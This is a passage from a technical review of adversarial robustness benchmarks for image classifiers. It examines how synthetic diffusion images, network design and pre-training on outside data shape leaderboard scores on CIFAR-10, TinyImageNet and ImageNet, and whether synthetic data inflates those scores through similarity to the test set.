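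The final model also trains on generated images from an improved pipeline. Its results appear alongside those of earlier methods such as GloRo (2021), which has a certified accuracy of 58.4% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. The difference in accuracy therefore combines the effects of the new layers and the new images.

Synthetic images also raised the certified accuracy of randomised smoothing, which works with ordinary networks, by 7.6 points, and *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* applies them to other certified defences. In the *LipNeXt* experiments, a larger network showed its advantage only when trained with synthetic images, whereas most of the redesigned WideResNets' leads shrank when such images were added.

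Certified models are also far less accurate than the leading empirical defences under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. The RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 includes one certified model, a five-layer network in 92nd place. It is provably robust on 32.24% of the test images and withstands the known attacks on 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. No other row in the table gives a lower bound.

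### Where architecture matters more

The small gap between the two WideResNet-70-16s understates what architecture can do, because it comes from very large networks trained with abundant data on an easy dataset. Gains near the top also take much more compute. By Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, ten times the training compute adds about three points there, so gaining one point takes slightly more than twice the compute. The vision transformer's lead of about 1.3 points at equal computation per image is equivalent to nearly three times the training compute.

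Architecture also determines the finished model's size and how much computation it takes to run, neither of which synthetic images affect. With CutMix and no added images, a RobustResNet-A2 reaches 60.00% robust accuracy, against 60.07% for WideResNet-70-16, with 39 million parameters instead of 267 million and little more than a quarter of the computation. A leaderboard sorted by robust accuracy would rank the two about equally despite these differences.

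Small networks seem to benefit more from better design. PSSiLU added 4.54 points to a ResNet-18 and 2.69 to a WideResNet-28-10. With a million synthetic images, Peng and colleagues' design rules improved WideResNet-28-10 more than twice as much as WideResNet-70-16, even against the stronger baselines. Some of the gain on WideResNet-28-10 comes from extra computation, because the redesigned network needs about 1.8 times as much as the plain version.

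The strongest case for architecture comes from ImageNet. Peng and colleagues trained these networks with ordinary multi-step adversarial training and tested them with AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Design | Plain | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.96% | 44.14% |
| ResNet-101 | 39.78% | 46.26% |
| WideResNet-101-2 | 42.00% | 48.94% |

The redesigned ResNet-50, with 26 million parameters, beats the plain WideResNet-101-2, which has 127 million. In experiments by Gowal and colleagues, five million synthetic images raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-152 on ImageNet by 0.86 to 2.27 points. The gain from the design rules on this dataset was several times as large.

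The same may hold wherever a generator adds little. TinyImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training images each. When Wang and colleagues trained a generator on those images alone and added a million of its samples, the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 rose from 21.56% to 23.40%. This 1.84-point gain is about a fifth of what a million synthetic images add on CIFAR-10, and no larger than the gains from several network redesigns without added data.

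## Tests for overlap between synthetic images and the test set

Every comparison so far assumes that a network with a higher score on the CIFAR-10 test set would also do better on new photographs. Pan and colleagues question this for models trained on synthetic images. They argue that large synthetic datasets effectively contain near-duplicates of particular test images, which gives these models what they call an "Implicit Information Advantage". If this advantage inflates their scores, a new architecture trained without synthetic images ranks too low for that reason as well as for having less training data.

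They report three results:

- Synthetic datasets are significantly more similar to the test set than the original training images are.
- The test images that benefit most from synthetic data are the ones with the highest similarity scores.
- Training on a small fraction of the synthetic images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, can give robustness comparable to training on all of them.

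This similarity can arise without a leak of the test set. Pan and colleagues attribute it to sampling, since a generator that produces enough images will produce some that resemble any given test image. They conclude that benchmarks may overestimate how robust models are on new images, and they call for different evaluation protocols and more transparency. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) cite this conclusion when they ban synthetic data from their comparison, but Pan is the first author of both papers, so the second is not independent support.

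The conclusion does not follow from the three results. All of them could hold even if every score on the leaderboard were accurate.

### What similarity in feature space means

To measure how alike two images are, researchers pass both through a trained network and compare the features it computes, usually by the straight-line distance or the angle between the two lists of feature values. Comparing pixels directly works poorly because shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change most of its pixel values. A test image's similarity to a dataset is its similarity to the closest image in that dataset.

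The choice of network affects which images count as similar. Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, tried three networks on CIFAR-10 for a related purpose: DINOv2, which computes general visual features, SSCD, which is trained to detect copies, and an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. A copy detector responds to versions of the same picture, but a classifier may compute nearly the same features for two different white horses in the same pose, so high similarity in a classifier's features is weak evidence of duplication.

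Robustness on a synthetic image also does not transfer directly to a similar test image. If a network resists every change of up to 8/255 on the synthetic image, the triangle inequality guarantees only that it resists changes of up to $8/255 - r$ on a test image that differs by at most $r$ in every pixel value. The guarantee disappears once $r$ reaches 8/255, and two separate photographs almost always differ by more than that in at least one pixel value. A similar training image can still help, but only because the network generalises from it.

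### Larger datasets contain closer matches

The first result is what one would expect from the sizes of the datasets alone. Imagine a perfect generator whose images are independent draws from the same distribution as the photographs. With $n$ training photographs and $m$ synthetic images, every one of them is equally likely to be the closest to a given test photograph, so the closest is synthetic with probability

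$$\frac{m}{m+n}.$$

With 50,000 photographs, this is 95% for a million synthetic images and 99.9% for 50 million. The same would happen with 50 million new photographs, and nobody would then say that the test set had leaked.

If images vary in $k$ independent ways, the typical distance from a test image to the nearest of $m$ synthetic images shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/k}$. A thousand times as many images would halve the distance for $k=10$, but reduce it by only about a quarter for $k=25$. Because photographs vary in so many ways, sampling more images from a good generator is a slow way to produce near-duplicates of test images.

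A fair measurement compares equal numbers of images. Gowal and colleagues did this in the nearest-neighbour test they used to compare generators, taking 10,000 images each from the training set, the test set and a generator. The last column below gives the share of test images that were the closest test image to at least one generated image, a rough measure of how well the generator covers the test set.

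| Generator | Nearest neighbour is a training image | Nearest neighbour is a test image | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 33.76% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 39.06% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 48.29% |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 49.10% |

The diffusion model's images are closest to a training image as often as they are to a test image. Real training photographs cover 52.27% of the test set by the same measure, slightly more than the diffusion model's images do. Synthetic images are therefore no closer to the test set than real photographs are when the datasets are the same size, and the higher similarity of the full synthetic datasets probably comes from their size.

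Gowal and colleagues warn that distance in Inception features is a crude measure. When they repeated the test with features from another network, 31.20% of the diffusion model's images were closest to a training image and 26.39% to a test image. That difference is too large to be chance. It suggests that the generator produces images slightly too close to its training images, but there is no sign that they are especially close to the test set. The test is limited because a sample of 10,000 images would miss near-copies that occur once in a million, and because most current leaderboard entries use EDM or other generators newer than the one tested.

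### When a test score is unbiased

Let $f$ be a trained network, $R$ its true robust accuracy against a fixed set of attacks on the distribution that the test images come from, and $\hat R$ its score on $n$ test images. If the test images are independent draws from that distribution, and nobody used them to produce $f$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R] = R, \qquad \mathrm{sd}(\hat R)=\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}.$$

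For a network with 70% accuracy on 10,000 test images, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is 0.46 points. The formula does not depend on the training set. It holds even if the network was trained on 300 million synthetic images and some of them are very close to test images, because a new photograph from the same distribution would have equally close neighbours. Similarity that arises by sampling alone helps the network equally on the test set and on new photographs, so the resulting gain in robustness is real.

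The generators behind the main results seem to have been trained without test images. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* confirms that the EDM model used for Wang and colleagues' images was trained only on CIFAR-10's training set.

The test set slightly influences published models through the choice of settings. Wang and colleagues list test accuracies for seven values of the TRADES weight $\beta$ and use the value with the highest robust accuracy, 63.35%. The next two values gave 63.29% and 63.23%, so choosing the best one can hardly have inflated the result by more than a few tenths of a point. Researchers who train without synthetic images often tune their methods the same way, so neither group gains much advantage over the other.

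The same reasoning applies to the second result of Pan and colleagues. A generator produces many images similar to typical photographs of a class, such as a side view of a car on a road, while an unusual photograph has few close neighbours in any dataset. A network has more to learn from where images are plentiful, so one would expect typical test images to gain more from synthetic data, and new photographs should show the same pattern. A correlation between similarity and benefit would point to inflation only if it were stronger for test images than for comparable photographs outside the test set.

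### The experiment with 1% of the images

The third result is the most striking. If training on the 1% of images most like the test set works about as well as training on the whole dataset, that resemblance may explain the high scores.

The size of these datasets is one reason for caution. In sets of 20 million to 300 million images, 1% is 200,000 to 3 million images, at least four times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. In a set of 50 million, 1% is 500,000 images, or 50 for every image in the test set.

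Experiments by Wang and colleagues indicate how well a 1% subset performs when it is not chosen for similarity to the test set. With 500,000 synthetic images, their WideResNet-28-10 made 83% of the gain it made with 50 million. With 200,000, it made 56% of the gain it made with 20 million. Whether 1% counts as "comparable" therefore depends heavily on the size of the full set.

These figures only approximate the results for a random 1%. Wang and colleagues selected their one million images by a classifier's confidence, and if they drew the smaller sets from these, those were not random samples either. The runs were also too short to use all the images in the larger sets, so longer training would probably widen the gap between 1% and 100%.

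A larger problem is that choosing synthetic images by their similarity to the test set puts information from the test set into the training data. Even a generator of random noise would, given an astronomical number of samples, produce some that look like the test photographs. A network trained on only those samples could score well on the test set, but all of its information about photographs would have come from the selection.

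Specifying a selection of 500,000 images out of 50 million takes about 4 million bits, or 400 bits for each test image, whereas naming the class of an image takes only 3.3 bits. Most of the information in an actual selection would be useless to a classifier, but the selection could in principle pass on a great deal about the test set.

The model trained on the selected 1% therefore no longer meets the condition for an unbiased score, while the model trained on the full dataset still does. If the two score the same, the first may be less robust than the second on new photographs. The experiment casts doubt on the first model's score, although Pan and colleagues use it as evidence against the full dataset.

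### Selection can help without any leak

A selected subset may outperform the obvious control, a random 1%, for reasons unrelated to individual test images. Sehwag and colleagues scored six million images from a diffusion model using a classifier that distinguishes real from synthetic images, the kind used in their measure ARC. They sorted the images by score into ten groups of 600,000 and trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the CIFAR-10 training set. The group that looked most realistic gave the most robust network, which did up to four points better than the network trained on the group that looked least realistic.

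Synthetic images that resemble test photographs are presumably also more realistic than average. If so, training on the 1% of synthetic images most similar to the test set would work better than training on a random 1%, and so would training on the 1% most similar to any other set of real photographs.

Nieth and colleagues selected images in a way that did not involve the test set at all. They used dynamic uncertainty, a measure of how much a network's confidence in the correct class fluctuates over training. They computed it under attack for 100,000 synthetic images and also used scores from the original training photographs. To estimate it for other synthetic images, they averaged the scores of the nearest neighbours in feature space. They then kept half of a set of two million images and trained a WideResNet-28-10 with the settings of Wang and colleagues:

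| Million images kept out of two million | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.13% | 80.79% |
| By dynamic uncertainty | 62.29% | 80.89% |
| By dynamic uncertainty, equal share from each class | 63.56% | 81.28% |

Under ℓ∞, the same selection rule does 0.84 points worse than random selection when it ignores class balance and 0.43 points better when it preserves class balance. A control for the 1% experiment therefore has to match the selected images in class balance as well as number.

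Keeping half of a large set is also a much milder selection than keeping a hundredth, and the effect of a selection rule can reverse as the subset shrinks. When Nieth and colleagues removed a quarter of the original CIFAR-10 training images, removal by dynamic uncertainty gave 52.58% under ℓ∞ and random removal gave 47.58%. When they removed half, dynamic uncertainty gave 41.04% and random removal gave 44.93%. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* draws its million images at random from five million, which avoids such complications.

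### Controls that would separate the explanations

Four comparisons would help to interpret the 1% experiment:

- Train on a random 1% with the same class balance. If the network does as well as with the most similar 1%, the synthetic dataset is simply larger than it needs to be, and similarity has nothing to do with it.
- Train on the 1% closest to real photographs outside the test set. If this does as well, what matters is resemblance to real photographs in general. If it does much worse, the selection has passed on information about the test images.
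- Remove the images closest to test images and train on the rest. If robust accuracy hardly changes, near-duplicates cannot explain the score. A large fall would be harder to interpret, because the removal leaves gaps in the training data exactly where the test images are.
- Train on the full dataset and test on new photographs. If resemblance to the old test images inflated the score, the gain from synthetic images will be smaller on the new ones.

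Only the last comparison directly tests the claim that full datasets inflate scores. A difference between the two ways of choosing 1% of the images would show that using the test set to choose training images raises a model's score, but the full dataset isn't chosen this way.

The second comparison needs no new photographs, because one can split the test set. Call the halves $A$ and $B$. Choose the synthetic images most similar to those in $A$ and train a model $f_A$ on them, then do the same with $B$ to get $f_B$. With $\hat R_A$ and $\hat R_B$ for the scores on each half, the effect of having seen the test images during selection is

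$$\tfrac12\Big[\hat R_A(f_A)-\hat R_A(f_B)+\hat R_B(f_B)-\hat R_B(f_A)\Big].$$

If one half is harder than the other, or one model is better everywhere, the difference cancels out. If the two models disagree on 15% of the images, the standard deviation of the result is about 0.4 points, so an effect of one point or more would probably be visible. The procedure requires two training runs on a small dataset, which is little compute by the standards of this field.

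### Duplicates within CIFAR-10 and memorised images

Synthetic images could more plausibly inflate scores through overlap with the test set. The argument that test scores are unbiased depends on the test images being independent of the training images, which is not quite true in CIFAR-10. Barz and Denzler found many exact and near-duplicates between the training and test sets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as Aghabagherloo, Abadi and colleagues (2025) report in *Impact of Data Duplication on Deep Neural Network-Based Image Classifiers*. Networks were less accurate on ciFAIR, a version of the datasets without these duplicates.

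Diffusion models also sometimes memorise individual training images and reproduce them almost exactly, as Carlini and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). If a reproduced image has a near-duplicate in the test set, the synthetic dataset will contain a near-duplicate of a test image, even though the generator was not trained on the test set.

Duplicates can inflate a robustness score only slightly unless they are very common. Suppose 3% of the test images have duplicates, and a network resists attacks on 70% of the other images and on all of the duplicated ones. Its score would be 70.9%, an overestimate of 0.9 points. A network trained without synthetic images has the same duplicates in its training set. If it resists attacks on 54% of the other images and on all of the duplicated ones, its score would be 55.4%, an overestimate of 1.4 points. Duplicates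 could therefore slightly reduce the measured advantage of synthetic data.

Robust overfitting makes this more likely, because a network that overfits to its training photographs should also do better on near-duplicates of those photographs in the test set. A network trained mostly on synthetic images depends less on any single photograph.

Extra copies of training images are unlikely to help. Aghabagherloo and colleagues randomly duplicated some CIFAR-10 training images and found that this did not considerably improve an ordinary network and made an adversarially trained network less accurate. Images from a diffusion model that only reproduced its training set would probably have a similarly poor effect. But a million images from a good diffusion model raise robust accuracy by six to nine points, so most of that gain must come from images that are not copies.

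Outside photographs carry a different risk, because they may include the test images themselves. CIFAR-10's test images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so Carmon and colleagues removed near-duplicates of them from the 500,000 extra photographs they took from that collection. Removal is clearly right in this case, because a model would not have trained on copies of the new photographs it meets in use.

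### New photographs and shifted test sets

If synthetic images raised scores only because they resembled the CIFAR-10 test set, the gains should disappear on other images. Indirect evidence comes from a WideResNet-28-10 that Gowal and colleagues trained only on DDPM images. It scored 5.74 points lower on the CIFAR-10 test set than on new DDPM images, which it could not have seen during training. However, new synthetic images may be easier to classify than photographs, so the experiment cannot rule out that overlap slightly inflated the test scores.

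*OODRobustBench* (2024) is the largest study of robust models on other kinds of images, covering 706 models and about 60,700 evaluations under attack. "OOD" stands for out of distribution, meaning inputs that differ systematically from the training data. Some evaluations use images that differ in natural ways from the original test set, and others use six kinds of attack that the models were not trained against.

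Robust accuracy falls severely under these shifts. Models with higher robust accuracy on the original test set still tend to have higher robust accuracy on the shifted ones. The relationship is strong and close to linear, so a model's original score predicts its robustness under shift fairly well. *OODRobustBench* uses this relationship to predict that existing methods are unlikely to reach high robustness under shift, however much they improve on the original test set.

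The correlation is reassuring for leaderboards in general, since a ranking based on accidents of one test set would not carry over to others. It is weaker evidence about synthetic images in particular. With 706 models spread over a wide range of scores, the correlation could be strong even if models trained on synthetic images were all two or three points less robust under shift than the line predicts. To find out, one could fit

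$$R_{\text{shifted}} = a + b\,R_{\text{original}} + c\,G,$$

where $G$ is 1 for models trained with synthetic images and 0 for the others. If the slope $b$ were 0.8 and synthetic images inflated the original scores by three points, $c$ would be about −2.4.

A negative $c$ would still have two possible explanations. The scores on the original test set could be inflated, or the generator could reproduce CIFAR-10's style of photograph so closely that the classifier is less accurate on other styles. In the second case, the original scores would be accurate, but the models would be less useful on other images than those scores suggest.

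The first explanation would be easier to check with a test set from nearly the same distribution as CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10.1 comes close. It contains about 2,000 photographs that researchers later drew from the same parent collection, following the original selection procedure as closely as they could. At a robust accuracy of 65%, a score on 2,000 images has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, which is too large to separate neighbouring models on the leaderboard but small enough to detect substantial inflation. Wang and colleagues found that 20 million synthetic images and a longer training schedule together raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 by 12.74 points. If half of this gain came from resemblance to the test set, the gain on CIFAR-10.1 would be only about six points.

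Gains can also shrink on new photographs because even a carefully replicated dataset differs slightly from the original. The comparison should therefore include networks that improved in other ways, such as by being larger or training on extra photographs from outside the dataset. If all the gains shrink in the same proportion, the synthetic images are not the cause.

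## Generators and starting weights trained on outside data

The tests for overlap took it for granted that the generator had learned only from the benchmark's own training photographs, as it had for the main CIFAR-10 results. A generator that has learned from other photographs can pass on information that the benchmark's training set does not contain, so the label "no extra data" no longer fits. With $S$ for the benchmark's training images, $G$ for the synthetic ones and $\theta$ for the unknown facts about the true distribution, as before, and $O$ for the outside photographs,

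$$I(\theta; S, G) \le I(\theta; S, O).$$

The right-hand side can be much larger than $I(\theta;S)$, which is the limit for a generator trained on $S$ alone.

The same inequality holds if $G$ stands for a network's starting weights. These are usually random, but a team can also start with a network already trained on another dataset (pre-training) and continue training it on the benchmark (fine-tuning). The same outside photographs can therefore influence a model through either a generator or its starting weights.

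### TinyImageNet with two generators

Wang and colleagues state that their generators used no outside data except on TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. For that dataset, they tried two versions of EDM, one trained only on TinyImageNet's training set and one trained on ImageNet. All the results below are for a WideResNet-28-10, and those in the first and third rows come from Gowal and colleagues.

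| Source of one million synthetic images | Share of original images | Batch size, epochs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 512, 400 | 21.56% |
| EDM trained on TinyImageNet | 40% | 512, 400 | 23.40% |
| Older diffusion model trained on ImageNet | 30% | 1,024, 800 | 26.66% |
| EDM trained on ImageNet | 20% | 512, 400 | 31.30% |

Images from the TinyImageNet generator add 1.84 points to the baseline, and images from the ImageNet generator add 9.74. The two EDM runs use the same network, number of synthetic images, batch size and number of epochs, but different mixtures of original and synthetic images, which could account for some of the 7.90-point difference between them. However, Gowal and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the best mixture depends on the generator, so using the same mixture for both would not necessarily have been fairer.

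ImageNet has 800 classes that TinyImageNet lacks, and more than 1,200 training photographs per class, compared with TinyImageNet's 500. The experiment does not show whether the extra classes or the extra photographs per class helped. Training a third generator on ImageNet's photographs of the 200 shared classes would separate the two effects.

If some of TinyImageNet's test photographs are among the ImageNet photographs used to train the generator, the test score may be biased. Comparing the two sets of files would show whether they overlap.

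A benchmark table that listed only the network and the number of synthetic images would describe the two EDM runs identically. Their scores differ by more than four times the 1.76 points that a redesigned WideResNet-28-10 gained on CIFAR-10 with a million synthetic images.

### Pre-training on ImageNet for CIFAR-10

In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a WideResNet-28-10 on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, also with adversarial training, for only five epochs. Its accuracy under a 20-step attack was 57.4%, compared with 45.8% for a network trained from random weights. Pre-training also raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100, from 24.3% to 33.5%. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed on either dataset.

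Most of this gain does not depend on ImageNet containing the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 CIFAR-10-related classes from the pre-training data, a smaller network's accuracy under attack fell by only 1.04 points. However, pre-training without adversarial attacks gave no substantial robustness.

However, the network trained from random weights was a weak baseline. It resisted attacks on all its training images but on fewer than half the test images, which is severe robust overfitting. Early stopping, which reduces this overfitting, was not yet standard. Under AutoAttack, the pre-trained network scores 54.92%. Rebuffi and colleagues later got 54.44% from the same architecture with random starting weights, early stopping and a better training recipe. Pre-training might still add several points to that recipe, but the 11.6-point gain is partly due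 to the baseline's older recipe.

Vision transformers depend on pre-training much more. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) adversarially trained three sizes of XCiT on ImageNet, then fine-tuned each for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10. XCiT is a transformer that computes attention between feature channels instead of between patches. The smallest model, XCiT-S12, reached 56.14% robust accuracy. When trained from random weights for 300 epochs, it reached 39.49%, or 47.88% with synthetic images from Sehwag and colleagues.

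Starting weights can therefore reverse a comparison of architectures:

| Network | Random starting weights | Pre-trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 54.44% | 54.92% |
| XCiT-S12 | 39.49% | 56.14% |

The transformer is 15 points behind the WideResNet when both start from random weights and 1.2 points ahead when both are pre-trained. These scores come from three teams with different recipes, so the exact difference in how much pre-training helped each network means little. But pre-training still helped the WideResNet about five points less than it helped the transformer if we use the 11.6-point gain that Hendrycks and colleagues measured against their own baseline.

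Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal concluded that pre-training is necessary on small datasets, which was reasonable given the synthetic images they had. Wu and colleagues have since reached 71.31% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a different transformer and 50 million images from a better generator. This is far above any of the XCiT transformers that Debenedetti and colleagues trained.

RobustBench consistently gives these models a tick for extra data, both the three XCiTs (44th, 46th and 57th place) and the pre-trained WideResNet-28-10 (60th). Models trained directly on outside photographs, such as that of Carmon and colleagues, get the same tick, and none of the four rows has a note that mentions ImageNet. Synthetic images normally get a cross, so a team could train a generator on ImageNet, use its images for CIFAR-10 and get no tick unless the organisers asked about the generator.

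### Starting weights on ImageNet itself

On ImageNet, starting weights matter even when they come from the benchmark's own photographs. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, compared random weights with those of an ordinary, non-robust classifier trained on the same 1.2 million images. They crossed this with a change of architecture, replacing a stem that cuts the image into separate patches with one made of ordinary convolutions. The networks were a vision transformer (ViT-S), a modern convolutional network (ConvNeXt-T) and a hybrid design (Isotropic ConvNeXt-S). Each had 50 epochs of adversarial training at 4/255, and AutoAttack gave these results:

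| Network | Random weights: patches | Random weights: convolutions | Pre-trained: patches | Pre-trained: convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 37.6% | 41.6% | 42.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 33.5% | 38.9% | 41.8% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 34.4% | 39.1% | 44.3% |

The better starting weights add 4.5 to 9.9 points, and the new stem adds 0.5 to 5.2. For ViT-S, the new stem's advantage doubles from 2.6 to 5.2 points when training starts from the ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the leads of most redesigned networks shrank with more training images.

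The pre-trained networks differed partly because no published weights existed for the new stem. Singh, Croce and Hein took the published weights for the rest of the network and trained the whole network for another 100 epochs without attacks. The resulting classifiers had more training than the published ones but were slightly less accurate, so the new stem did not get an obviously better start.

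The stem's effect also depends on the attack. With random starting weights, the new stem raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under an ℓ2 attack, a type not used in training, from 28.9% to 40.2%. With pre-trained weights, both versions scored 42.4%. Adding heavy augmentation put the new stem ahead again, by 47.8% to 38.1%. Testing only one of these recipes would have made the stem look either irrelevant or very useful against ℓ2 attacks.

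Adversarial training on ImageNet can fail completely if it starts from poor weights, and an ordinary classifier's weights help it through the early epochs. They also make other training choices possible, such as heavy augmentation. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal found that training ConvNeXt-T with heavy augmentation collapsed, and recommended weak augmentation. With pre-trained weights, heavy augmentation worked from the beginning and added 4.9 points.

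Outside photographs did not add to this benefit. Singh, Croce and Hein also started from classifiers trained first on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million images, and then in the ordinary way on the benchmark's own photographs. Compared with weights from the benchmark alone, robust accuracy changed by +0.2 points for ConvNeXt-T after 50 epochs, −0.3 for ConvNeXt-T after 300 epochs, and −0.4 for a larger transformer. A label for outside data would mark these three models, which gained at most 0.2 points from it, but not the models that gained up to 9.9 points from their starting weights. A reader therefore needs to know both whether a model used outside data and how it was initialised.

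The model that does better on ImageNet does not always do better after fine-tuning. At 8/255, ConvNeXt-T with the new stem beat XCiT-S12 on ImageNet by 29.6% to 25.0%, but after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 it scored 55.97% to XCiT-S12's 56.14%. A larger ConvNeXt led the largest XCiT by 4.5 points on ImageNet, but after fine-tuning it led by only 0.59 points on CIFAR-10 and trailed by 0.84 on CIFAR-100. Singh, Croce and Hein expect that better fine-tuning settings would help their networks, so the comparison may understate their networks' performance.

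### Training on images from the web

The large gains on ImageNet have come from adversarial training on photographs from outside the dataset. Wang, Li and colleagues' billion-parameter transformer set a record under ℓ∞ attacks. It also beat the previous records by 14.2 points under ℓ2 attacks and 12.9 under ℓ1. Its design is standard, with no component meant to improve robustness.

Wang, Li and colleagues trained their transformer on 5.12 billion samples at 84 by 84 pixels, drawn from ImageNet and the web-image collection DataComp-1B, and then on about 45 million at higher resolutions. That is about 16 times as many images as the best ConvNeXt of Singh, Croce and Hein processed in 250 epochs on ImageNet alone. The ConvNeXt reached 56.28% and the transformer 71.0%, but the transformer has about 11 times as many parameters. These results cannot show how much of the 14.7-point gap is due to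 data, model size or length of training.

A second, somewhat smaller transformer trained on the same images with the same schedule reached 69.8%. The larger network's size therefore added 1.2 points, a small part of the lead over models trained only on ImageNet.

*Double Visual Defense* (2025) extends the approach to CLIP, a type of model that learns to match web images with their captions and can then classify a picture by comparing it with the name of each class. Earlier defences briefly fine-tuned a finished CLIP model on adversarial examples. *Double Visual Defense* trains the model from scratch on adversarial versions of web-scale data, and the result is about 20% more robust on ImageNet than the best earlier models. Both approaches use web images, so a label for outside data would not distinguish them, even though they differ in how much of the training was adversarial.

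This fits the results with starting weights. Ordinary pre-training on ImageNet-21k added no robustness, but robustness from adversarial pre-training on ImageNet transferred to CIFAR-10. The comparison is loose because the datasets and networks also differ.

### Training-set size across 36 models

The survey by Zimmerli and colleagues covers a much wider range of data. Its 36 classifiers faced six types of change to the image: random shifts in colour and brightness, two families of geometric masks, inserted objects, common corruptions and changes of artistic style. None of these uses the network's gradients. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the change causes the model to get wrong. With $D$ for the number of training images, the average rate in percent follows

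$$\text{success rate} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} D.$$

The correlation between training-set size and network size is 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues included the number of parameters $N$, they got

$$\text{success rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} D - 12.53\,\log_{10} N.$$

The coefficient for data is 85% smaller in the second formula than in the first. In this sample, ten times the data goes with networks about 1.6 times as large, and by the second formula that difference in size alone lowers the success rate by 2.7 points. Between the smallest training set (1.2 million images) and the largest (22 billion), the fall attributed to data is 13.5 points under the first formula but only 2.0 under the second. Data and network size are confounded here as they are on the leaderboard, except that here accounting for size reduces the effect attributed to data.

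Neither formula accounts for the quality of a dataset. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million selected images, has a success rate of 10.3%, about half what the second formula predicts. The survey also leaves gradient attacks to future work, so its coefficients can't be used to estimate how many points of AutoAttack accuracy a larger dataset would add.

### Text-to-image generators

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion are trained on a vast number of captioned web images, so a classifier trained on their output depends on outside data even if its own training set contains no photographs.

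In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers that other teams had trained only on images generated from text descriptions. One of them, a ResNet-50, was trained on 1.2 million images, whose descriptions combined an ImageNet class name, a broader category and a place. None of the classifiers had adversarial training, so the test used a very weak attack, 20 steps of PGD at 1/255.

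| Network | Training images | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Photographs | 80.12% | 16.71% |
| ResNet-50 | Synthetic | 42.89% | 1.27% |
| ViT-B | Photographs | 76.78% | 20.45% |
| ViT-B | Synthetic | 50.96% | 5.06% |

Lower accuracy on unaltered images does not explain the whole difference, because the ResNet-50 trained on photographs kept 21% of its accuracy under attack, while the one trained on synthetic images kept 3%.

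On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Gowal and colleagues got a more robust network by training on a million diffusion images alone than by training on the original photographs. However, they used adversarial training, so the two experiments differ too much to isolate the generator's role. The experiments do show that a generator trained on more outside images need not be more useful, because its images may look unlike the benchmark's. ImageNet no doubt helped on TinyImageNet partly because TinyImageNet is a subset of it.

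Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues found that mixing photographs with synthetic images gave better robustness than synthetic images alone, and that the wording of the descriptions mattered. Mixing is the usual practice in adversarial training, so a text-to-image generator could well help there. Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues also suggest that generators trained on web images may already capture ImageNet's distribution, since ImageNet's photographs came from the web. For the same reason, the generator's training images could include some of the test photographs.

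### What each source would have to disclose

Four cases cover the examples above, in order of how far the outside data reaches:

| Generator or starting weights trained on | Example | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's training set | EDM for CIFAR-10; ordinary ImageNet weights for ImageNet | Confirmation that nothing else was used; number of synthetic images; length of pre-training |
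| A larger dataset that contains the benchmark | ImageNet generator for TinyImageNet | The dataset; photographs per shared class; whether it includes test images |
| A different labelled dataset | XCiT pre-trained on ImageNet for CIFAR-10 | The dataset; shared classes; whether pre-training was adversarial, and at what limit |
| Images from the web | DataComp-1B; Stable Diffusion | The collection or generator version; any descriptions used; the result of a search for test images |

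A team cannot supply the last item if the generator's developer has not released the training set. The team can still search its own synthetic images for copies of test photographs, but it cannot show that the generator was never trained on those photographs.

These disclosures have to cover every trained component. A team that fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on CIFAR-10 could truthfully say that it trained its generator on CIFAR-10, even though Stable Diffusion had already been trained on outside data. The classifier that labels or selects synthetic images can also bring in outside data if it started from ImageNet weights.

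A completely strict rule would be impractical, however. Even FID relies on a network trained on ImageNet, and Wang and colleagues used FID to help choose among eight settings for the number of denoising steps. That choice conveys at most three bits of information, which is negligible compared with what a generator or starting weights can carry from training on a million outside photographs.

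## Proposed rules for benchmark tables

### A ban on added data

The strictest way to make defences comparable is to forbid all added images, as Pan and Yao do in the FastAT Benchmark. The benchmark covers fast adversarial training, which saves time by using one or a few attack steps instead of PGD's many. The main risk of these methods is catastrophic overfitting, where robust accuracy suddenly drops to almost zero during training while accuracy on unaltered images stays high.

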